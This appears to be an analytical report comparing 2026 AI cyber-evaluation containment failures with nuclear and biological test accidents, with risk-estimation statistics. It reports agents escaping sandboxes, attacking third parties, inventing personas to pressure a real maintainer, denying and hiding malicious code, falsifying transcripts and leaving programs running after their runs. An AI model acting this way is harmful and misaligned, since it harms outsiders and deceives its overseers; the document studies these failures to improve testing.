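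The company's pre-release tests did not show that the problem was this serious. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The company thought to test for this behaviour only after seeing it in a badly configured test.

### Replicating the incidents in a simulation

Anthropic then simulated the situation to measure how often its models would behave this way. The model received a capture-the-flag task on a realistic imitation of the internet, and the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Another AI model, acting as an auditor, ran the scenario. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The figures below come from 150 runs of this task and from a separate set of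 coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the capture-the-flag task. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, but still took a severely harmful action in nearly a third of their runs. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, but did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 at capture the flag. A tester who had seen only the coding results might have concluded that Mythos 5.1 was safe to run behind a weak boundary.

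Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had correctly expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. If an artificial-sounding message gave the simulation away, the model's behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people.

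This problem may be hard to avoid, because a fully realistic test of whether a model will attack real systems would put real systems at risk. The simulated rates are therefore most useful as a reason not to rely on a model's restraint. Testers can't use them to predict how many of their next 1,000 runs would cause harm outside the test environment.

The company also built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat for rewards did in 38 per cent of runs. This somewhat supports OpenAI's view that flawed training tasks contributed to the original incident.

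### The AI Security Institute's exercise

AISI's exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one and gave the agents internet access by design. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, with the companies' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break through that barrier.

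AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By these figures, about 21 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, against 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs were not independent. The open internet connected them to one another as well as to outsiders. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

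Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. The agent invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

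The agent had considered whether all this was real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI, however, says the evidence of what the agent believed is mixed.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. An agent that caused the same trouble over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

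AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think no solution existed within the scope. But agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain everything. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction.

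AISI's most important admission is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Willison finds it unsurprising that agents with no network restrictions and no filters attacked real targets. That seems a little easy to say afterwards, since AISI describes this set-up as common practice and 112 of the runs stayed within the limits.

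### Reviews by outsiders

Nearly everything public about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR's researchers can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. AISI also planned a METR review and was still settling its scope in August. METR does not appear to have published findings from either review by early December.

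In a METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a general risk report that Anthropic had written in August, rather than the four incidents. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it asked for no redactions. The review therefore can't be used to confirm what happened in the incidents.

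In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular does not appear to have published the paper yet.

### An unknown pathway and an accepted one

The people responsible for the Irregular tests wrongly believed that the tests were cut off from the internet, and they could have checked. In the test with the shared name, the agent's machine had a direct connection, so one attempt to load an outside website from it would have revealed the mistake. At least one other test would have needed a more thorough check, because its route to the internet ran through the simulated targets.

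Such a check would not have helped AISI, whose staff knew that the connection was open but were wrong about what the agents would do with it. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to Willison, agents on a web research task there had some access to the web and spent weeks using public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. Testers may approve a connection for reading or downloading, but it may also let agents write and send things.

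The January intrusion used an internet connection the testers did not know about and went unnoticed for about seven months, whereas AISI found its problem within three days. People who think a test is offline have little reason to watch its internet traffic. The testers also mistakenly told the models they were offline, and Anthropic's July explanation relied heavily on this. The AISI incident weakens that explanation because Mythos 5 treated real people as part of the exercise even though nobody appears to have told the agents that they were offline.

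AISI also had a recent warning, as its exercise began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in both. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, though it did not say so publicly for another week. AISI could have postponed the exercise with little apparent downside while it reconsidered its usual practice, since four days is not long for a government body to do so.

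## Which errors recur, and where AI tests differ

The AI testers of 2026 repeated several of the nuclear and biological testers' errors, but only one appears in every case where a test certainly took place. In the table, "partly" means the error took a milder form or the evidence is mixed. Aralsk has no marks because nobody has shown that a test caused the outbreak.

| Case | Source strength underestimated because something was left out | Pathway missed or judged minor | People nearby did not know of the boundary | Boundary carried over from weaker tests | Warnings seen but not acted on | Outsiders found out first |
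|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Starfish Prime, 1962 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Baneberry, 1970 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Aralsk, 1971 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wardang Island, 1995 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
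| Irregular's tests, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| AISI's exercise, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

These marks involve judgement, and another reader of the same records might change several of them.

Every team overlooked a pathway or thought it minor, from the flies on Wardang Island to the package service at OpenAI. The choice of cases partly explains this, since an effect that gets outside a boundary must have had some route. But testers can know every route and still underestimate how far an effect will travel along it, and none of these cases looks like that. Bravo would have been an example if it had harmed people only through a blast wave that reached farther than expected.

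A less common error is underestimating the strength of the thing being tested. Bravo's designers left out the contribution of one lithium isotope. OpenAI seems not to have accounted for cooperation between its agents, which it describes as unexpected. Agents that share discoveries can do more than any one of them alone. At Baneberry, wet ground made the bomb act like a larger one. On Wardang Island, staff measured how the virus spread while they were removing the carcasses that flies fed on, so they may have underestimated the spread. AISI knew that its agents could hack, but had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people to get what they needed.

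Islanders, fishermen, companies and a software maintainer were all exposed to tests without knowing where the hazard zone ended. Baneberry and Wardang Island are exceptions. The workers exposed at Baneberry were on the test site, and for Wardang Island the South Australian government had a plan for the mainland. Starfish Prime is a partial exception, because people in Hawaii knew about the test but satellite owners could not have known which orbits to avoid.

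Only AISI has said plainly that it kept a boundary from when models were weaker. OpenAI comes close when it writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The more general error is to assume that what held in one set of conditions will hold in another. In the older cases, the earlier tests were often different rather than weaker. Baneberry's planners relied on experience from drier ground, and the Wardang Island team relied on a success in winter.

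Some entries in the column on warnings look more like warnings in hindsight than they did at the time. The Baneberry hole kept caving in, but so had other holes where nothing leaked. The response to the alert at OpenAI on 27 June is harder to excuse, because responders had already worked out that agents were moving through the company's network. Nobody seems to have seen any warning before the intrusions at Irregular.

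The Hugging Face incident is the only clear case in which outsiders found out before the testers. Bravo's testers themselves detected the fallout on the islands, but they learned about the fishing crew from the press. At AISI, a member of the public had called the agent's code malicious without knowing where it came from. Irregular's tests were not a case of outsiders finding out first, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing.

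Outsiders who do notice something may not be able to interpret it. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that many of the experts Bailey spoke to assumed a foreign government was behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face also tried to analyse the attack with American AI models, but the work involved real attack code and was blocked by filters that the attacking models had been running without. The company had to use a Chinese model instead.

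### Why the errors persist

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers came to see the damage as acceptable because each shuttle had returned safely. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the security blog Embrace The Red, applies the idea to companies that gradually come to rely on AI output they have no good reason to trust.

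Some of the evidence from OpenAI fits this well. An employee told Booth, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." OpenAI had apparently come to treat escapes as bugs to fix and move on from. The day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic had an early sign too. In April it disclosed that an internal deployment of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

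Deviance is especially hard to recognise in cyber evaluations, where agents are expected to hack. The alert of 27 June was about agents scanning OpenAI's network, which on-call staff could easily have taken for normal test activity aimed at the wrong target.

Vaughan's idea explains less when people haven't had a series of near misses to get used to. Bravo's planners had only one earlier explosion of that size to learn from. The people responsible for the Irregular tests didn't know about the open connection, so they couldn't have become complacent about it.

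The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. The danger is greatest in systems that combine what he called interactive complexity, where parts can interact in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

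OpenAI's package service is a good example. The company set it up partly as a safety measure, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public software registries directly, but it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes. OpenAI's technical report says that security gaps often come from human error or from "the combination of several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", which is close to Perrow's argument. Baneberry fits that argument too, because each dangerous feature of the site had been present at other tests without causing a leak.

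But Perrow's theory can be used to excuse too much. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the intrusion into Hugging Face, which is too long to count as tight coupling by any ordinary standard. At Irregular, two companies misunderstood each other about whether a connection was open, a simple failure of the kind Perrow distinguished from the accidents his theory explains.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work every day with few serious accidents. Staff there treat small failures as signs of larger ones, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, regardless of rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared this view with Perrow's,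 using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow.

Of these cases, the review panel set up after Baneberry came closest to being a high-reliability organisation. A single member with doubts could delay a test, and only four of more than 200 later tests failed by the panel's definition. One person also intervened during Bravo, when a radiation officer started evacuating Rongerik without waiting for orders. At OpenAI, by contrast, one team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about them.

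AI developers may not be able to copy these organisations. A carrier crew practises the same landings thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly. AI testers also repeat their work thousands of times, but the model changes every few months. They could probably become very reliable at running a sandbox, but much less reliable at predicting what a new model will do inside it.

Vaughan's account seems the most useful of the three for the AI cases. At both OpenAI and AISI, staff had information that should have worried them, but the risk had come to look routine.

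### Schedule and secrecy

The records show schedule pressure in fewer cases than one might expect. The United States prepared the Starfish Prime series in a hurry after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Irregular usually has only two or three days to test a model before its release. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, one day after it told the developer of the package service about a serious flaw. The quick restart left little time to ask what the agents had been doing, but it doesn't prove that anyone had a deadline. At Bravo, the schedule caused a different problem. The task force had orders to wait, so it missed slightly better winds.

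A more common error is keeping information secret from the people who most need it. Bravo's testers told only their own units about their radiation exclusion area, and doctors in Aralsk would have had no warning of a smallpox test.

AI companies can also largely decide what to tell the public. According to Bailey, the Hugging Face intrusion would not have triggered the reporting rules in the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion. Booth reports that Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final version.

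Even a few days' delay in disclosure can matter. If Anthropic had immediately announced that it was stopping its cyber evaluations, AISI might have postponed its own exercise, although it had not done so after OpenAI's disclosure.

### An agent looks for gaps

Radioactive gas escaped at Baneberry through a fault that happened to pass close to the bomb. A fault a kilometre away would probably have made no difference. An AI agent that cannot finish its task may examine every part of its surroundings, so a gap anywhere can matter. OpenAI warns that agents may find and abuse an environment's only misconfiguration.

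A virus is somewhere in between. It doesn't search for a way out, but if it infects many animals, it comes into contact with many possible carriers.

This searching also happens outside the largest AI companies. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a basic capture-the-flag exercise at Armadin, a security start-up, in which an agent tried to break out of its virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be on the host system. Armadin's staff had to learn to give agents rules of engagement and to stop them constantly looking for flags. In another company's test, a misconfigured firewall let an agent leave the tester's network and start scanning other systems.

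A safety margin of extra distance protects people from debris even if the forecast is somewhat wrong, but an agent can search for gaps, so closing nine out of ten may only mean that it takes longer to find the tenth. This happened to OpenAI in July, when its agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

But an agent can also hold back. Some of the Claude and Gemini models stopped when they recognised a real company, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. An agent's behaviour at a boundary depends partly on how it interprets the situation. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* contrasts OpenAI's model, which seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle, with Anthropic's, which believed it was in an isolated environment. The contrast is too sharp, because Anthropic later found that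 Mythos 5 had ignored good evidence that its surroundings were real. Still, instructions and training give AI testers a form of containment, however weak, that bomb testers lack.

### Repetition, shutdown and records

Even in its busiest years, the United States conducted only dozens of underground nuclear tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one round of a single evaluation. A mistake in setting up an AI test can therefore affect thousands of runs before anyone notices. But with so many runs, testers can also see rare behaviour that might never show up in a few dozen, and study it before they release the model.

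Testers can also stop an AI run in seconds if someone is watching. The anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but runs evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. So agents doing everyday work had more supervision than agents told to hack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says OpenAI essentially left its models unattended for days.

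Shutting everything down was slow even after the alert on 19 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents had left behind automated programs that sent information to other agents after their own runs had ended.

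AI tests leave much better records than the historical tests did. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and could date the first and last to the minute, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. For the historical tests, specialists still disagree about which part of Bravo's cloud produced most of the fallout, and no public record gives the date of a smallpox test near Aralsk. AI researchers can also replay a run from the middle, as Anthropic did.

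Calling the logs complete would still be an overstatement, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Anthropic points out that a model's written reasoning does not always include all of its reasoning. Logs also help only if someone reads them, and no one examined the record of Anthropic's January intrusion for about seven months. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind models' capabilities.

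### A new source every time

Nevada's testers could rely on unchanging physics, but each new AI model is a new source of hazard, so a sandbox that contained one model may fail to contain the next. Even models from the same family can differ, because much of a model's behaviour comes from the later stages of training.

Bravo was closer to an AI test in this respect. Lithium's behaviour was as fixed in 1954 as it is now, but that did not help the designers, who had never exploded a bomb of that kind and did not yet know how the fuel would behave.

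The source can also change during an AI test. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a single assessment at the start. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his argument that a long-running task can create new risks as the model acquires new capabilities, and that testers should reconsider whether to continue after each change. This fits what happened in July, when agents that found the message board gained access to tools and stolen credentials they had not had when their runs began.

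Some parts of an AI test do not change with the model's capabilities. If a machine has no physical connection to the internet, even a stronger model cannot use a software flaw to get online from it. Uncertainty about new models therefore matters most where containment depends on software or on the model's own restraint.

### The harm so far

The AI incidents have done far less harm than most of the older ones. Bravo made people ill and contaminated an atoll, and three people died in the Aralsk smallpox outbreak, whose source is uncertain. The public record of the AI incidents includes stolen data and credentials, a deleted account and a lot of repair work, but no injuries. Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026) found no indication of massive data theft or lasting damage in the companies' disclosures.

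The incidents may have caused little harm so far partly because the agents were only seeking flags and information about scoring, which gave them no reason to destroy anything. Luck also played a part. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. AISI credits the vigilance of people outside the test for preventing harm in several cases, but testers cannot count on such vigilance. The small amount of harm is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable model would do after a similar mistake.

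### Whether these were ordinary misconfigurations

Critics of the nuclear comparison say the AI incidents had mundane causes. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes them to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blame preventable weaknesses in human-built environments. Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher, told Xinhua that the breakout at OpenAI happened only because the company had deliberately turned off its safeguards.

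"Misconfiguration" describes the Irregular tests well, but not AISI's exercise, where staff had opened the connection on purpose. It covers only part of what happened at OpenAI, where agents exploited flaws unknown to the software's developer. Anthropic argued in July that the failure was operational, but by September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in its models. Soltan's point is reassuring about released products but less so about capability tests, because testers usually switch off those safeguards.

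Most of the nuclear and biological failures were ordinary oversights too, though the critics seem to assume they were something grander. An ordinary mistake can do great harm if the thing under test is dangerous enough. Bravo's designers left a reaction out of a calculation, mistakes in a ship's radio room delayed the survey flights, and Baneberry's planners did not know about a fault near the bomb. If a test caused the Aralsk outbreak, someone may simply have failed to check a research ship's route.

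Others suspect hype. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its model's abilities conveniently served as an advertisement. Antani, a security practitioner quoted by Axios, accused the leading labs of fear-mongering. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the marketing theory ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for days. The companies may well benefit from sounding powerful, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so the event can't have been a publicity stunt. Gkoutzis did not dispute that the intrusion happened. He thought the real story was that a company had failed to contain its own test and a third party had suffered the consequences, as also happened with Bravo.

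The comparison is most misleading about how hard the errors were to avoid. In at least one of the Irregular tests, a single attempt to load an outside website would have revealed the open connection. Bravo's planners had no similarly easy way to find out how wide the cloud would be.

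## How much confidence a calculated boundary deserves

Testers who cannot check directly whether a boundary will hold have to calculate it. Suppose they put the chance of harm outside it at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of harm only if the argument behind the number is sound. The overall chance also has to allow for a flaw in the argument:

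P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

The vertical bars mean "given that". In the example, the argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of harm if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and harm follows. The calculated risk adds about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated risk alone. Nearly all of the total comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation would hardly reduce it.

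With the same two guesses, a calculated risk of 10 per cent would barely change. But those guesses suit an unusually careful argument about an unlikely disaster. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of fallout reaching an inhabited island at 0.1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the forecaster's model is badly wrong, and a 50 per cent chance that fallout reaches the island if it is, the overall chance of fallout reaching the island is about 5 per cent.

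### Where flaws come from

An argument can go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. People make arithmetic errors even when lives depend on the result. Ord and colleagues estimate from studies of hospital drug charts that staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers don't deserve retraction.

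Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

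The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see, and anyone who can observe this must live on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden any danger.

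### The ignition calculation and Bravo's yield

The first nuclear test, Trinity, raised a similar question in 1945. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that this might release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion using pessimistic assumptions, but still wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

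The Los Alamos physicists were right that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, designers at the same laboratory predicted that the Bravo test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues use Bravo as an example of a model that was too narrow, since the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction.

One success and one failure are too few to estimate an error rate. The success is also weak evidence that such calculations are reliable, because if the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the mistake.

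Still, one reason to trust the ignition calculation more is that the physicists only had to show that energy losses would exceed gains. They could deliberately exaggerate the gains and check whether the conclusion still held. Bravo's designers had to predict the actual yield, and their answer was too low because they left out a reaction. Testers of AI models are in a better position when they can argue as the ignition physicists did, for example by assuming that the model can exploit any software flaw it can reach and then working out what it could do.

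### The objection that these numbers are guesses

Nobody can measure the chance that an argument is flawed, and the chance of harm if it is flawed is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available. In their example, raising both guesses from one in 1,000 to one in ten would raise the estimated chance of harm from one in a million to one in 100. Because its answer can change that much, the formula is a poor way to decide exactly where a boundary should go.

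It can still show that the original one in a billion deserves little trust, because almost any plausible guesses give a much higher total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a more extreme figure from a physicist speaking in Oxford, who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a European accelerator, below one in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

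*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough estimates on practical grounds. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' judgement, and they still have to make the decision if they refuse to choose a number. This seems right, though a tester can often postpone a test while someone looks for better evidence.

Past failures can also replace some of the guesswork. After Baneberry, the Nevada panel had high confidence in nearly every plan it approved, yet four of more than 200 tests, just under 2 per cent, failed by the panel's own definition. Those testers knew their rock and bombs well, so a team that claims a much smaller chance of failure for its first test of a new AI model needs a better argument than the panel had.

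Another objection is that a flawed calculation could just as easily overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but a calculated chance close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall. They also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how a falling pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Dangerous tests are different because there are known ways they could do harm.

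Their argument could also be flawed, but they calculate that even someone who thought it 90 per cent likely to be wrong should raise the one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

A second argument for a boundary adds confidence if it would fail for different reasons than the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider held that any black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out fast-growing black holes. Bravo's forecasters had three safety margins, but all three depended on the same mistaken model of the cloud.

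### How far off experts' error bars are

Scientists usually publish a measurement with error bars, a range meant to show how far off it might be. Later, better measurements show whether the range was wide enough. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison for physical constants in 1986, and *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises their results. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) extended the comparison to other measurements and to forecasts. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities with one another.

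The table shows how often the differences exceeded a given number of standard deviations, the unit in which uncertainty is usually stated. The expected shares assume that errors follow a bell curve.

| What the experts estimated | Size of miss | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants (Henrion and Fischhoff) | Over 2.3 | 2% | 10–40% |
| Particle and nuclear measurements (Shlyakhter) | Over 2 | 5% | 15–30% |
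| Particle and nuclear measurements (Shlyakhter) | Over 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Population and energy forecasts (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, from a fitted curve) | Over 2 | 5% | almost 50% |
| The same quantity at different laboratories (Bailey) | Over 5 | 0.00006% | 12% |

Large misses are far more common than the experts' figures imply. The forecasts look especially bad partly because the forecasters had not said how likely the truth was to fall inside their ranges, so Shlyakhter had to assume 68 per cent. But he also left out the worst misses. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), he reports dropping about a quarter of the energy forecasts because they missed by more than 100 times their stated uncertainty.

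Experience did not correct the overconfidence. Physicists' measurements of how long a neutron lasts moved closer to the accepted value over the years, but their error bars also shrank, so the misses stayed just as large relative to the error bars. Similarly, American energy forecasts for 1990 were somewhat more accurate when made in 1987 than in 1983, but the forecasters were also correspondingly more confident.

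Shlyakhter recommends widening error bars by a factor based on past mistakes. A range for a physical measurement would need to be about twice as wide as the bell curve suggests to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. His formula implies that ranges for population and energy forecasts would need to be roughly four times as wide as the bell curve suggests. One of Bravo's senior theorists had speculated that the yield might be 20 per cent above the 6-megaton estimate. Widening that margin fourfold gives 10.8 megatons, well short of the actual 15. A standard correction can make up for ordinary overconfidence, but it may not cover a reaction that everyone left out of the calculation.

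Bailey gives another example of a factor nobody thought to include. For the first five years of experiments at LEP, an earlier European collider, physicists did not know that electric current leaking from local railway lines was flowing through the machine and disturbing its magnetic field. Better monitoring eventually revealed this.

Some experts judge their uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, who predict many similar events and soon learn whether they were right. Even at Bravo, the important winds stayed within normal forecasting error, while the untested model of the cloud was wrong. AI testers quickly learn whether a model solved its task, but they may not learn whether it stayed inside the boundary unless someone checks.

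### Forecasts of AI progress

The energy forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, but recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

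In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems that AI had found. Todd had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. Three of his five formal forecasts are within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too low.

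This record covers a short period, and skill at mathematics is not the same as skill at escaping a sandbox. Testers can also test the actual model, so they don't need to forecast 18 months ahead. But if they keep a boundary that someone judged safe for an older model, as AISI did with its open internet connection, they are in effect forecasting what the newer model can do. When they have to guess, the record suggests assuming that the new model is stronger than it seems.

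Todd blames some of his errors on misreading low scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A tester who sees a model succeed at 4 per cent of escape attempts, up from 2, should therefore not assume that the next model will succeed at only 6 per cent.

### What a record of runs can prove

AI testers can also estimate risk by counting incidents. If every run has the same chance *p* of an incident, and no run affects another, the chance of *n* runs without an incident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no incident occurs, the upper limit on *p* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For more than a few dozen runs, this limit is close to 3/*n*.

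| Runs | Highest rate still possible if nothing happened | Chance of at least one incident if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 7% | 0.04% |
| 122 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 141,006 | 0.002% | 76% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 95% |

Even if none of AISI's 122 runs had produced an incident, the true rate could have been as high as 2.5 per cent, or 250 incidents in the next 10,000 runs. Five of the seven models had no incidents, but together they accounted for only 44 runs. At a rate of one incident per 100,000 runs, a set as large as the one Anthropic searched in July would probably contain at least one. A company would need about 300,000 runs without an incident to rule out a rate higher than one in 100,000.

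Small samples also give imprecise estimates when incidents do occur. In AISI's exercise, 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope, which is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 36 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 1 of 35 runs, which is compatible with a rate from under 0.1 to about 15 per cent. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large between two equally risky models only about one time in 50. The models therefore probably differed under those conditions, but the samples are too small to establish by how much.

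### Why these rates do not carry over to the next test

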